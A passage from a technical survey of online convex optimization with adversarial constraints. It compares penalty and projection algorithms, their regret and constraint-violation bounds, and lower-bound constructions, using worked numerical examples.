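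$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) + V\left(\tilde f_t(x_t) - \tilde f_t(x^*)\right) \le \hat f_t(x_t) - \hat f_t(x^*).$$

Over the first $t$ rounds, the changes in $\Phi$ add up to $\Phi(Q_t)$ and the right-hand sides add up to the regret on the surrogate losses. AdaGrad bounds that regret. The scaled functions have slope at most $1/(2D)$, so the surrogate in round $\tau$ has slope at most $(V + \Phi'(Q_\tau))/(2D)$. Substituting this into the AdaGrad bound and simplifying gives

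$$\Phi(Q_t) + V\cdot\mathrm{Regret}_t \le V\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\Phi'(Q_\tau)^2}.$$

The running total never falls, so the last price is the highest. Replacing every price in the sum by the last one gives the central inequality:

$$\Phi(Q_t) + V\cdot\mathrm{Regret}_t \le \Phi'(Q_t)\sqrt{t} + V\sqrt{t}.$$

The AdaGrad bound applies only to convex functions. The surrogate is convex because the losses and constraints it adds together are convex and their weights are never negative.

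Common feasibility removes the comparator's penalty. If every fixed action were sometimes unsafe, a term $\Phi'(Q_\tau)\,\tilde g_\tau(x^*)$ would remain on the right-hand side in each round where $x^*$ was unsafe. The factor $\Phi'(Q_\tau)$ can grow exponentially, so even small violations by the comparator could make the bound useless.

The AdaGrad bound holds for any sequence of convex losses, so it applies to the surrogate losses even though they depend on the learner's past actions. For the same reason, the adversary may choose each loss and constraint after seeing the learner's action.

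### From one inequality to two bounds

Set $V = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$. Since the slope of $e^{\lambda Q}$ is $\lambda$ times its height, the central inequality becomes

$$\mathrm{Regret}_t \le \sqrt{t} + 1 - e^{\lambda Q_t}\left(1 - \lambda\sqrt{t}\right).$$

The bracket is at least 1/2, so dropping the last term only weakens the bound. The scaled regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{t} + 1$. Multiplying by $2GD$ to undo the scaling gives, for every $t$ up to $T$,

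$$\mathrm{Regret}_t \le 2GD\left(\sqrt{t} + 1\right).$$

To bound the violation, keep the last term. The scaled loss differs between any two actions by at most 1/2, so the scaled regret can't be below $-t/2$. This leaves

$$\tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_t} \le \sqrt{t} + 1 + \tfrac{t}{2} \le 1 + 2t.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q_T \le 2\sqrt{T}\ln(2(1+2T))$, and undoing the scaling gives

$$\mathrm{Violation}_T \le 4GD\,\ln\left(2(1+2T)\right)\sqrt{T}.$$

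Negative regret is what defeated the fixed penalty. It can be just as negative here, but it now only appears inside a logarithm.

A quadratic penalty, $\Phi(Q) = Q^2$, would do worse. Its derivative is $2Q$, so the central inequality becomes $Q_t^2 + V\cdot\mathrm{Regret}_t \le 2Q_t\sqrt{t} + V\sqrt{t}$. Since $2Q_t\sqrt{t} - Q_t^2$ is at most $t$, regret is at most $\sqrt{t} + t/V$. To keep this at order $\sqrt{T}$, $V$ must be about $\sqrt{T}$. But regret can be as low as $-t/2$, so the inequality allows $Q_T^2$ to reach order $T^{3/2}$, which makes the violation bound $T^{3/4}$. Several earlier methods had this rate.

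The quadratic penalty works better when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. For such losses, Sinha and Vaze get regret of order $\log T$ and hard violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. If regret is non-negative, the violation bound falls to order $\log T$, so violation can exceed that order only if the learner outperforms the best safe action.

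### The penalty at work

In the moving-limit example, $G = D = 1$ and the loss and constraint are equally steep, so with $V = 1$ a learner above the limit moves down only once the multiplier on the constraint exceeds 1. A run of 10,000 rounds gives $\lambda = 0.005$. The learner starts at 1, and the limit stays at 0.5 for the first 6,000 rounds.

| Round | Action | Hard violation so far | Price after the round |
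| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.74 |
| 4,239 | 1 | 2,119.5 | 1.00 |
| about 4,500 | 0.5 | about 2,200 | 1.24 |

For more than 4,000 rounds the learner takes the most permissive action available, even though every round shows that this action is unsafe. By then it has incurred half the violation the theorem allows. Once the price passes 1, the learner comes down to the limit within about 270 rounds.

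The penalty persists once it has built up. Suppose the limit rises to 0.9 after round 6,000. The learner climbs to the new limit in about 30 rounds, because the penalty applies only above it. If the limit drops back to 0.5 after round 8,000, the learner needs only about 100 rounds to come down, because the penalty is still above 1.

The slow start comes mostly from setting $V = 1$. With $V = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$, the penalty on violation outweighs the loss from the first violation, so the learner in this example starts to come down immediately. The same proof then gives regret of at most $2GD(\sqrt{t} + 2\sqrt{T})$ and hard violation of at most $4GD\ln(2(1+\sqrt{T}))\sqrt{T}$. Compared with $V = 1$, the regret bound at the end of the run is about three times as large and the violation bound is roughly halved. An operator who cares more about safety than lost performance would probably prefer this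 setting, though both settings give the same rate up to logarithms.

### How earlier methods set the price

The field began with an effort to reduce computation. Mahdavi and colleagues study constraints that are fixed and known from the start, so a learner could stay safe by projecting onto the safe set after every step. But this projection can take a lot of computation when the set has a complicated shape, so they let the learner leave the set temporarily and require only that it satisfy the constraints in total by the end.

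One algorithm uses a second player to set the penalty weight, raising it when the learner violates a constraint. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its terminal violation is of order $T^{3/4}$. A variant has no terminal violation, but its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$.

Neely and Yu allow the constraints to change and get order $\sqrt{T}$ for both regret and terminal violation. Their penalty is quadratic, so the weight on violation is its running total, which they call a virtual queue. Slack reduces the queue, though never below 0. Their regret bound requires only common feasibility, but their violation bound needs a strict-feasibility margin $\varepsilon$. The action with this margin lowers the penalized loss by $\varepsilon$ times the queue in each round, and the learner does nearly as well. Once the queue is of order $V/\varepsilon$, this reduction outweighs everything that could make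 the queue grow. With $V = \sqrt{T}$, the queue stays at order $\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$.

(Sinha and Vaze list this method among those that solve an expensive optimization problem in every round. Neely and Yu show, however, that the step reduces to a projection onto $X$, so the cost per round should be about the same for both algorithms.)

*Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, drops the margin and bounds hard violation instead. The algorithm's penalty weight increases only when constraints are violated. The weight never falls below $\sqrt{t}$, because a weight near zero could lead the learner to take aggressive actions. For changing constraints, the algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and hard violation of order $T^{3/4}$.

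For fixed constraints, the same algorithm keeps hard violation below a constant. Each new action does well on the constraint function from the previous round, which is also the next function if the constraint is fixed. If the constraint changes, the violation bound must also include the distances between consecutive actions, which can add up to order $T^{3/4}$. Guo and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could improve on this without a margin while keeping regret at $\sqrt{T}$, and Sinha and Vaze have since given one that does.

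### Why the margin matters

In the moving-limit example, the margin $\varepsilon$ is the lowest limit of the whole run, so a limit of 0.001 on a single day sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 for every day. A violation bound of $\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$ is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/\sqrt{T}$, because total violation can't exceed order $T$. Neely and Yu's bound deteriorates faster. It includes a term for how far the actions move between rounds, and this term grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the bound becomes uninformative at a margin of about $T^{-1/4}$.

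Some algorithms don't take the margin as an input but still have bounds that depend on it. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* gives one with violation of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, but its guarantee can still be weak when the margin is tiny. Sinha and Vaze's violation bound doesn't contain a margin.

Knowing an action that is safe by some margin $\varepsilon$ can still help. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Ghosh, 2026) uses such an action in a wrapper around any algorithm that has regret and violation bounds. When the constraints are convex, one possible way to use the safe action is to mix it into every action the algorithm chooses. If the algorithm's terminal violation is at most $C$, mixing in a share $\theta = C/(\varepsilon T)$ lowers the total constraint value by enough to cancel $C$, provided that $\theta$ is at most 1. The learner then has no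 terminal violation, but its regret can increase by up to $GDC/\varepsilon$, so the regret bound is weaker when the margin is smaller.

### Guarantees at every moment of the run

Sinha and Vaze's algorithm needs $T$ in advance, because it sets $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$. Its regret bound grows with $\sqrt{t}$ during the run, but its violation bound is the same in every round, so the guarantee allows the learner to incur all of the permitted violation early. The example above shows that this can be a problem.

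The usual remedy for an unknown horizon is the doubling trick, which restarts the algorithm after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, each time with a horizon twice as long. This preserves the rates, but each restart resets the running total of violations to zero, so the learner has to violate the constraints again to rebuild its penalty on violations.

Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, avoid restarts by letting $\lambda$ shrink as the run goes on. This creates a difficulty in the proof. If $\lambda_t$ falls while $Q_t$ stays put, the penalty $e^{\lambda_t Q_t} - 1$ falls as well, so the last price is no longer guaranteed to be the highest. Their solution is to scale up the old running total by the factor $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ before adding the new violation, which means that

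$$\lambda_t Q_t = \lambda_{t-1} Q_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,\tilde g_t(x_t).$$

The product $\lambda_t Q_t$ then never falls, and neither does the penalty. Since the scaling factor is at least 1, $Q_t$ is never less than the true scaled violation, so a bound on $Q_t$ still bounds the violation.

The proof also needs the sum of all $\lambda_t^2$ to stay below 1/4, however long the run. A sequence proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ shrinks slightly too slowly, because its squares add up to a multiple of $\log t$. Sarkar and Sinha therefore divide by a few extra logarithmic factors, which reappear in the result. For every $t$, regret is still at most $2GD(\sqrt{t} + 1)$, and hard violation is of order

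$$\sqrt{t}\,(\log t)^{3/2}\log\log t.$$

The constants are large enough that this violation bound beats the trivial one, $GDt$, only after about four million rounds.

The algorithm did better in simulations than these constants suggest. The task was to route network traffic under delay limits, using data based on real network measurements. The algorithm had lower regret and violation than the doubling trick and outperformed Sinha and Vaze's algorithm, which was given the horizon.

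### Limits drawn at random

The comparator is usually stronger when constraints are drawn at random, because it only has to be safe on average. An algorithm's guarantees for arbitrary constraint sequences may therefore not carry over to the random setting.

Suppose the limit in the moving-limit example is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Only actions up to 0.2 are safe in every round, so Sinha and Vaze's theorem compares the learner with 0.2. But an action of 0.5 earns two and a half times as much as 0.2 and is safe on average, because its constraint value is 0.3 half the time and −0.3 the other half.

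The proof does not carry over to the stronger comparator. Sinha and Vaze clip negative constraint values to zero, and after clipping, the action 0.5 has an average constraint value of 0.15, so its penalty no longer vanishes even on average. The algorithm therefore has to keep the negative values, but then the running total can fall. If it peaks before the end, the last weight on the constraint is not the highest, and the final step in proving the central inequality fails.

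Earlier methods used a margin to keep the running total under control. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a correction in every round. Their running total follows

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is, up to constants and a small extra term,

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau\le t}\Phi'_\tau(Q_\tau)^2} - \sqrt{\sum_{\tau<t}\Phi'_\tau(Q_\tau)^2}}{\Phi'_t(Q_t)}.$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is again an exponential penalty whose $\lambda$ shrinks over time. The proof multiplies each $R_t$ by that round's constraint weight, which cancels the denominator. The differences then add up to $\sqrt{\sum_t\Phi'_t(Q_t)^2}$, the term that the old proof could no longer bound.

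The penalty weight in round $t$ depends only on constraints from earlier rounds, so it is independent of the new random constraint. The comparator's expected penalty is therefore the expected weight times the comparator's expected constraint value. That value is at most 0, so the expected penalty is too. The exponential's slope is positive even when the running total is negative, so the surrogate losses remain convex.

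The corrections can't be too large, because the running total leaves them out and the true total constraint value is $Q_{T+1}$ plus the sum of all $R_t$. Yu and colleagues show that this sum is small enough to give expected regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and expected total violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, without a margin and without knowing $T$. They also prove nearly the same rates with high probability, so the guarantee applies to individual runs as well as to the average.

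This guarantee covers only terminal violation, so it suits a budget better than a physical hazard. A learner that settles at 0.5 in the example exceeds the limit by 0.3 in about half the rounds, so its hard violation grows linearly. For constraints that may change arbitrarily, Yu and colleagues clip the slack again and compare the learner only with actions that are safe in every round. Hard violation is then of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ at every horizon, without Sarkar and Sinha's additional logarithmic factors.

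## How small can the total violation be made?

The penalty method keeps regret at order $\sqrt T$ and hard violation at order $\sqrt T\log T$ for actions of any dimension $d$. Whether a better algorithm could reduce the violation further, and by how much, depends on $d$. If $d$ is as large as the number of rounds $T$, no algorithm can get below order $\sqrt T$. If $d=1$, a simple algorithm keeps the violation below a constant. For values in between, there is still a wide gap between the best known algorithm and the best known lower bound, though papers from 2026 have narrowed it. All of these results assume that some action is safe in every round and that the learner sees the whole constraint function after acting.

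### A new coordinate in every round

The $\sqrt T$ lower bound comes from Sinha and Vaze's version of the coin-flip example, where each round constrains a new coordinate. The available actions form a $d$-dimensional box with sides of length $1/\sqrt d$, so its diameter is 1. In round $t$, a fair coin requires coordinate $t$ to be either at most $1/(4\sqrt d)$ or at least $3/(4\sqrt d)$. These two limits are $1/(2\sqrt d)$ apart. Whatever value the learner picked, its violations under the two outcomes add up to at least this gap, so its expected violation is at least half the gap. Over $d$ rounds this comes to

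$$d\cdot\frac{1}{4\sqrt d}=\frac{\sqrt d}{4}.$$

The loss in each round is the distance from the coordinate to the limit set by the coin flip, so its expected value is also at least $1/(4\sqrt d)$. The action exactly on every limit has zero loss, so expected regret is at least $\sqrt d/4$. (Sinha and Vaze state $\sqrt d/8$, which is weaker than their example allows.) With $d=T$, expected regret and expected violation are both at least $\sqrt T/4$, which is 25 over ten thousand rounds and 250 over a million. The bound on violation holds even for a learner that ignores its losses, so accepting more regret can't bring violation below it.

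But the example needs as many dimensions as rounds, so a system with two adjustable settings runs out of new coordinates after two rounds. The adversary could toss again for an old coordinate, but only within the quarter of its range that is still allowed. The second toss for a coordinate therefore forces a quarter as much violation as the first, the third a sixteenth as much, and so on. All the tosses together force a violation of only $\sqrt d/3$, which is 0.47 in two dimensions no matter how many rounds are played.

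*Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) splits the coordinates into two halves and uses the coins on one half and the standard regret lower bound on the other. This forces regret of order $\sqrt T$ and violation of order $\sqrt d$ at the same time, which is the best known lower bound for algorithms in general. So when the number of dimensions is fixed, no known result rules out constant violation together with $\sqrt T$ regret.

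Sinha and Vaze point out that modern machine learning is typically high-dimensional, so a bound that doesn't depend on $d$ is useful there. But a system with a few safety settings is closer to the low-dimensional case.

### Constraints without losses

If the learner can ignore losses, it can keep total violation below a constant in any fixed dimension. The proof uses the nested body-chasing problem, in which a player sees a sequence of convex sets, each inside the last, and must move into each new set while travelling as little as possible. The player sees each set before moving, while the learner sees it only after acting, but the learner can play the player's latest point. As with any shrinking safe set, each violation is at most $G$ times the distance to the next point, so total violation is at most $G$ times the distance the player travels. Sinha and Vaze note that a player who always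 moves to the set's Steiner point, an average of its extreme points over all directions, travels a distance of order $\sqrt{d\log d}$ regardless of $T$. This distance leaves little room for improvement. *A Linear Lower Bound for Convex Body Chasing in Every Norm* (2026) cites a 1993 result by Friedman and Linial that a factor of $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

The combination of losses and limits makes the full problem hard. The best safe action is often on the edge of the safe set, so a learner with low regret keeps moving back towards the edge, where a small change in the limits can make its action unsafe again.

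### Projecting onto all the limits so far

Vaze and Sinha's algorithm takes a gradient step and then projects onto $S_t$, the intersection of all the safe sets revealed so far. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, as in ordinary online gradient descent, because $S_t$ always contains the comparator.

In one dimension $S_t$ is an interval, with some length $L_t$. The learner's action $x_t$ always lies in the previous interval, $S_{t-1}$. If the new limit makes it unsafe, the limit also removes everything between $x_t$ and the new interval, so the interval gets shorter by at least the distance from $x_t$ to $S_t$. The violations therefore telescope:

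$$\mathrm{Violation}_T\le G\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{dist}(x_t,S_t)\le G\sum_{t=1}^{T}(L_{t-1}-L_t)\le GD.$$

In the moving-limit example, the loss always favors higher actions, but this argument works for any losses, including ones that send the learner back and forth, because the learner can't return to a part of the interval that a limit has removed. The penalty method does much worse on some one-dimensional inputs. Vaze and Sinha construct one where its violation is of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

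In more dimensions, they prove that violation stays constant for certain shapes of safe set, such as balls or axis-aligned boxes. For other shapes, their bound is a quantity $\mathcal V$ that depends on the dimension, the shapes and the distances between successive sets. They have no general bound on $\mathcal V$, so their learner switches to the penalty method if $\mathcal V$ gets too large, and the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

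The projection algorithm also needs more information and computation than the penalty method. It requires the exact set where each constraint holds, stores every past constraint, and projects onto the intersection of these sets, which can become more complicated every round. The penalty method needs only the violation at the action taken and the slopes of the loss and constraint there.

### Two dimensions: area or perimeter

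In March 2026 Balasundaram and colleagues proved that in two dimensions the projection algorithm's hard violation is at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$, with regret still of order $\sqrt T$. They say researchers had widely believed that violation below $\sqrt T$ was impossible at this level of regret in two or more dimensions.

Suppose a new limit makes $x_t$ unsafe, and let $p$ be the distance from $x_t$ to the new set $S_t$. Draw a line through the nearest point of $S_t$, at right angles to the direction from $x_t$. Because $S_t$ is convex, all of it lies on the far side of the line. Let $w$ be the length of the part of the line inside the old set $S_{t-1}$. The new set is then smaller in two ways:

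- Its area is smaller by at least $\tfrac12pw$. This is the area of the triangle between $x_t$ and the two ends of the line segment, which was inside the old set and is outside the new one.
- Its perimeter is smaller by at least $\sqrt{p^2+w^2/4}-w/2$, because the boundary no longer has to go around $x_t$.

A narrow cut mainly reduces the perimeter, and a wide cut mainly reduces the area. For example, let $D=1$ and the violation distance be $p=0.01$. If $w=0.01$, the perimeter falls by at least 0.006, but the area is only guaranteed to fall by 0.00005. If $w=0.5$, the area falls by at least 0.0025, but the perimeter is only guaranteed to fall by 0.0002. Measuring only the perimeter or only the area would therefore miss some cuts almost entirely.

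To combine the two, multiply the area by $2/D$ so that it has the same units as the perimeter. The worst case for the proof is a width $w$ at which both reductions are equally small. Solving for that width shows that the larger reduction is always at least

$$\frac{p^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2D}}.$$

The perimeter is at most $\pi D$ to begin with, and the rescaled area at most $\pi D/2$. Neither can increase, so all the reductions together come to at most $\frac32\pi D$. Writing $p_t$ for the distance in round $t$,

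$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{3/2}\le\tfrac32\sqrt2\,\pi D^{3/2}.$$

By Hölder's inequality, the total distance $\sum_t p_t$ for a given sum of $p_t^{3/2}$ is largest when all the $p_t$ are equal. Each $p_t$ is then at most about $3.54D/T^{2/3}$, so the total is less than $4D\,T^{1/3}$.

With $D=1$, each cut at distance 0.01 uses at least 0.0007 of a budget of about 4.7, so at most about 6,700 such cuts are possible. Their distances add up to at most about 67.

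The argument does not extend easily to three dimensions. Volume, surface area and average width are the natural replacements, but Balasundaram and colleagues found that they give violation bounds worse than $\sqrt T$. Even in two dimensions, they suspected that the $T^{1/3}$ bound was too high, because the proof treats each round separately and ignores how the learner moves from one cut to the next. They conjectured that the algorithm's violation in this case is constant.

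### Paths that never turn back

Two months later, Sarkar and Sinha analyzed the whole path in *Improved guarantees for constrained online convex optimization via self-contraction* (2026). They show that the projection algorithm's hard violation is of order $\sqrt T$ in any fixed dimension, without the logarithm in the penalty method's bound. For strongly convex losses, the violation is logarithmic in $T$, compared with the penalty method's general bound of $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

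Their proof uses self-contracted curves, which are paths that never move away from a point they will visit later. For any three times $t_1\le t_2\le t_3$,

$$\|x_{t_2}-x_{t_3}\|\le\|x_{t_1}-x_{t_3}\|.$$

Walking from A to B and back breaks this rule, because the first leg leads away from A, where the path ends.

Suppose first that all losses are zero, so the learner moves only by projection. Every later action lies inside the current set $S_t$, and projecting onto a convex set never moves the learner further from any point in that set, so the path is self-contracted. *A Nearly-Linear Bound for Chasing Nested Convex Bodies* (Argue, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) makes the same observation about a player who always moves to the nearest point of the new set.

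*Rectifiability of Self-contracted curves in the Euclidean space and applications* (Daniilidis, David and colleagues, 2012) proves that the length of such a path is at most its diameter times a constant that depends only on the dimension. The main idea is that any two later points on the path are less than 90 degrees apart as seen from $x_t$, so there is a direction in which every later point is ahead of $x_t$ by at least a fixed fraction of its distance from $x_t$. Once the path leaves $x_t$, the rest of the path is narrower in that direction, and in nearby directions, by an amount proportional to the step. The mean width, which is the average length of the remaining path's shadow over all directions, therefore falls by at least a fixed fraction of each step. It starts at no more than $D$ and can't go below zero, so the steps add up to at most a fixed multiple of $D$.

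With zero losses, then, the violation is constant in any fixed dimension. The same reasoning fails once the learner takes gradient steps, because they can move it back towards places it has left. With step size $D/(G\sqrt t)$, the gradient steps total at most $2D\sqrt T$ in length, the same order as Sarkar and Sinha's violation bound. For strongly convex losses, the step sizes shrink like $1/t$, so the total length is of order $\log T$, which again matches the bound.

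Later papers disagree about how the $\sqrt T$ bound depends on the dimension $d$. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, describe it as independent of $d$, while Aggarwal states it only for fixed $d$. Both descriptions are correct if the exponent of $T$ is the same in every dimension but the constant factor varies with $d$.

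The constant could be very large. Argue and colleagues quote Manselli and Pucci's bound on the length of self-contracted curves. Its constant is about 6 in two dimensions, 21 in three and 770,000 in ten. Better proofs could lower these numbers, but the problem would remain, because Argue and colleagues also announce a proof that always moving to the nearest point can be exponentially worse than the best possible path as $d$ grows.

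An exponential constant matters only in very long runs, at least when losses are zero. A projection over a distance $p$ reduces the squared distance to any always-safe action by at least $p^2$. The squared projection distances therefore add up to at most $D^2$, so the distances add up to at most $D\sqrt T$ whatever the dimension, or $1{,}000D$ over a million rounds. In ten dimensions, Manselli and Pucci's constant gives a better bound only after about 600 billion rounds. But once gradient steps are included, the same argument gives only $T^{3/4}$, so it doesn't establish a dimension-free $\sqrt T$ bound. For a high-dimensional system, Aggarwal's more cautious description is safer to rely on.

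### Cutting a disc layer by layer

In July 2026 Balasundaram and colleagues showed that the projection algorithm's violation can reach order

$$T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$$

for any $d\ge2$. The exponent is 1/4 in two dimensions, 1/3 in three and 0.45 in ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the dimension grows.

In two dimensions, the safe set starts as a disc with the learner on its edge. The adversary draws a series of smaller circles inside the disc, all with the same center, the smallest having half the disc's radius. It then repeats two moves:

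1. It reveals a straight limit that cuts off a thin slice around the learner, just touching the next circle in. The learner is now outside the safe set by the thickness of the slice, and projection takes it to the next circle.
2. It sets losses that lead the learner along to a fresh point on the edge of the current layer.

After enough cuts on one layer, the adversary moves on to the next.

The construction works because thin slices of a disc are fairly wide; a slice of thickness $h$ has width of order $\sqrt h$. With $\sqrt T$ layers, each slice has thickness of order $T^{-1/2}$ and width of order $T^{-1/4}$, so each layer has room for about $T^{1/4}$ slices. That makes about $T^{3/4}$ cuts, each adding violation of order $T^{-1/2}$, for a total of order $T^{1/4}$. A run of $T$ rounds is just long enough for these cuts. Near the end of the run, the learner's steps can be as short as $D/\sqrt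 T$, so it needs about $T^{1/4}$ rounds to travel from one slice to the next, and $T^{3/4}$ such trips take about $T$ rounds.

With 10,000 rounds, a disc of diameter 1 and slope $G=1$, the adversary can use 100 layers and make 10 cuts in each. Each trip takes 10 rounds and each cut adds 0.0025 to the violation, so the total is 2.5. In higher dimensions, spheres replace the circles, and the adversary orders the points on each sphere so that consecutive points are close together.

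Every point within half the original radius stays safe throughout, so the adversary could use constraints that the center satisfies by a wide margin without changing the algorithm's behavior. A strict-feasibility margin, which some penalty methods need, therefore doesn't protect the projection algorithm here.

For two dimensions, this result disproves the March paper's conjecture that violation is constant. In the March paper's version of the algorithm, the learner projects onto $S_{t-1}$ and then onto $S_t$, while in the July paper's version it projects only onto $S_t$. But in this construction every gradient step stays inside the old set, so the extra projection changes nothing and the lower bound applies to both versions. The algorithm's worst-case violation in two dimensions is therefore between $T^{1/4}$ and $T^{1/3}$.

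Other algorithms may do better, because the adversary here relies on knowing exactly how the learner moves along the edge. A learner could stay further inside the safe set, as Argue and colleagues' player does by using the centroid, or center of mass. Any straight cut that removes the centroid of a convex set also removes at least $1/e$ of its volume, about 37%, so an adversary can't keep forcing the player to move by cutting off thin slices. If the set is thin in some directions, its volume can shrink a lot without its diameter changing much, so the method handles those directions separately. The player travels at most order $d\log d$ times the shortest possible distance. But a learner with losses often performs worse if it stays near the middle. Whether any algorithm can combine constant violation with $\sqrt T$ regret is still open, even in two dimensions.

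### The bounds in numbers

These are hard violations with $G=D=1$, so a single round can add at most 1.

| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest possible total | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Penalty method, any dimension: upper bound | 4,240 | 60,800 |
| Projection, two dimensions: upper bound | 86 | 400 |
| Projection, two dimensions: reached in the disc example | 2.5 | 8 |
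| Projection, one dimension: upper bound | 1 | 1 |
| Any algorithm, two dimensions: forced by coins | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Any algorithm, as many dimensions as rounds: forced by coins | 25 | 250 |

For fewer than about 1,100 rounds, the penalty method's bound is higher than the largest possible total violation, so it guarantees nothing. At ten thousand rounds, it allows 42% of the maximum. The two-dimensional projection bound is informative after about eight rounds, though a total violation of 86 could come from 86 rounds at the worst possible level.

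In high dimensions the upper and lower bounds grow at nearly the same rate, but at ten thousand rounds the upper bound is 4,240 and the lower bound is 25. Most of this difference comes from the constant 4 and the logarithm in the upper bound, which together multiply $\sqrt T$ by 42.

### Accepting more regret

An operator may be willing to lose more performance in exchange for less violation. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give an algorithm with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that controls this trade-off. Up to logarithms, its regret and hard violation are of order

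$$\sqrt{dT}+T^\beta\quad\text{and}\quad d\,T^{1-\beta}.$$

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension, the terms that depend on $\beta$ are:

| $\beta$ | Regret, $T^\beta$ | Violation, $T^{1-\beta}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | 32 |
| 5/6 | 100,000 | 10 |

If each round can gain at most 1, moving from the first row to the last cuts the violation to a hundredth but raises the possible loss from 0.1% to 10% of the maximum gain. Setting $\beta$ below 1/2 raises the violation without reducing regret, because the $\sqrt{dT}$ term remains. In two dimensions, the projection algorithm already has violation of order $T^{1/3}$ with only $\sqrt T$ regret, so the trade-off gives less violation only when $\beta$ is above 2/3.

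At $\beta=1$ the regret bound is linear, so the learner has no performance guarantee. The violation bound is then of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\sqrt{d\log d}$ for a learner that follows the Steiner point and ignores its losses. Some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable, because the coin example forces a violation of $\sqrt d/4$ at any level of regret.

Sinha and Vaze first solve a simpler problem, in which the learner chooses among $N$ experts. An expert can be any fixed option, such as a configuration of the system. The learner assigns the experts weights that add up to 1, and its loss and constraint value are the weighted averages of the experts' losses and constraint values. Here Sinha and Vaze obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}+T^\beta$ and hard violation of order $T^{1-\beta}\ln N$, again up to logarithms.

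The improvement depends on a small-loss regret bound, which grows with the comparator's total loss instead of the number of rounds. To see why this helps, suppose that losses and violations are between 0 and 1 and that one expert is always safe. As in the penalty method, the learner minimizes a surrogate made up of the loss plus a price times the violation. Let $P$ be the price at the end of the run, when it is highest. A surrogate loss can be as large as $1+P$, so an ordinary regret bound is of order $(1+P)\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The safe expert never pays the price, so its total surrogate loss is at most $T$ however high the price gets. A small-loss bound is therefore of order

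$$\sqrt{T(1+P)\ln N}+(1+P)\ln N,$$

in which $\sqrt T$ multiplies only the square root of the price.

The square root of a product is never more than the sum of its factors, so the part of the first term that depends on the price satisfies

$$\sqrt{TP\ln N}=\sqrt{T^\beta\cdot T^{1-\beta}P\ln N}\le T^\beta+T^{1-\beta}P\ln N.$$

The $T^\beta$ term becomes part of the regret bound. The other term is proportional to the penalty weight, and the exponential penalty can absorb it if $\lambda$, the rate at which the weight grows with past violation, is of order $1/(T^{1-\beta}\ln N)$. Violation is then of order $1/\lambda$, up to a logarithmic factor. With the ordinary bound, the learner had to set $\lambda$ to about $1/\sqrt T$, which kept the violation bound at $\sqrt T$.

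For an operator with 1,000 configurations, $\ln N$ is about 7. Over a million rounds with $\beta=2/3$, the regret bound is about 13,000 and the violation bound about 700, ignoring constants and further logarithms. Increasing the number of configurations to a million would only double the violation bound. If the system has to pick one configuration at random according to the weights because it can't blend them, the bounds apply to expected totals.

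Sinha and Vaze extend the method from experts to a continuous set of actions by covering the set with a grid and treating each grid point as an expert. A grid with spacing proportional to $1/T$ has about $T^d$ points, so $\ln N$ is about $d\ln T$, which accounts for the factor $d$ in the violation bound. But the learner has to update a weight for every point. Balasundaram and colleagues list the computation per round as order $T^d$, which is about $10^{12}$ operations for three dimensions and ten thousand rounds.

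Sinha and Vaze avoid the grid by also assuming smoothness, meaning that slopes change at a rate of at most $M$. Their learner then needs only gradients. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{MT}+T^\beta$ and its violation is of order $M\,T^{1-\beta}$ up to logarithms, so the bounds depend on $M$ instead of the dimension.

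## What if no single action stays safe throughout?

The bounds in the last section assume that at least one action stays safe in every round, and they compare the learner only with such actions. If the safe set moves back and forth, this comparison can be uninformative even when the assumption holds. Suppose the limit in the moving-limit example rises and falls at a steady speed between 0.2 and 0.8. The best always-safe action is 0.2, but a system that followed the limit would gain 0.5 per round on average. A learner that settles at 0.2 has no static regret, yet it gains 0.3 less per round on average than that system, or 3,000 less over ten thousand rounds.

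If there is also a lower limit, as in the earlier example of a window that jumps, there may be no action that is always safe. The comparator then has to be dynamic, and the bounds depend on how much the problem changes.

### Measuring the movement

One measure of change is path length, the total distance a comparator moves. Let $P^*$ be the path length of the sequence that takes the best safe action in every round, and let $P_{\min}$ be the shortest path length of any safe sequence. If the window stays between 0.4 and 0.6 while the loss alternately favors high and low actions, the best safe action moves 0.2 each round. But staying at 0.5 is always safe, so $P_{\min}$ is 0.

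Variation measures the change in the constraint functions themselves:

$$C_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{x\in X}|g_t(x)-g_{t-1}(x)|.$$

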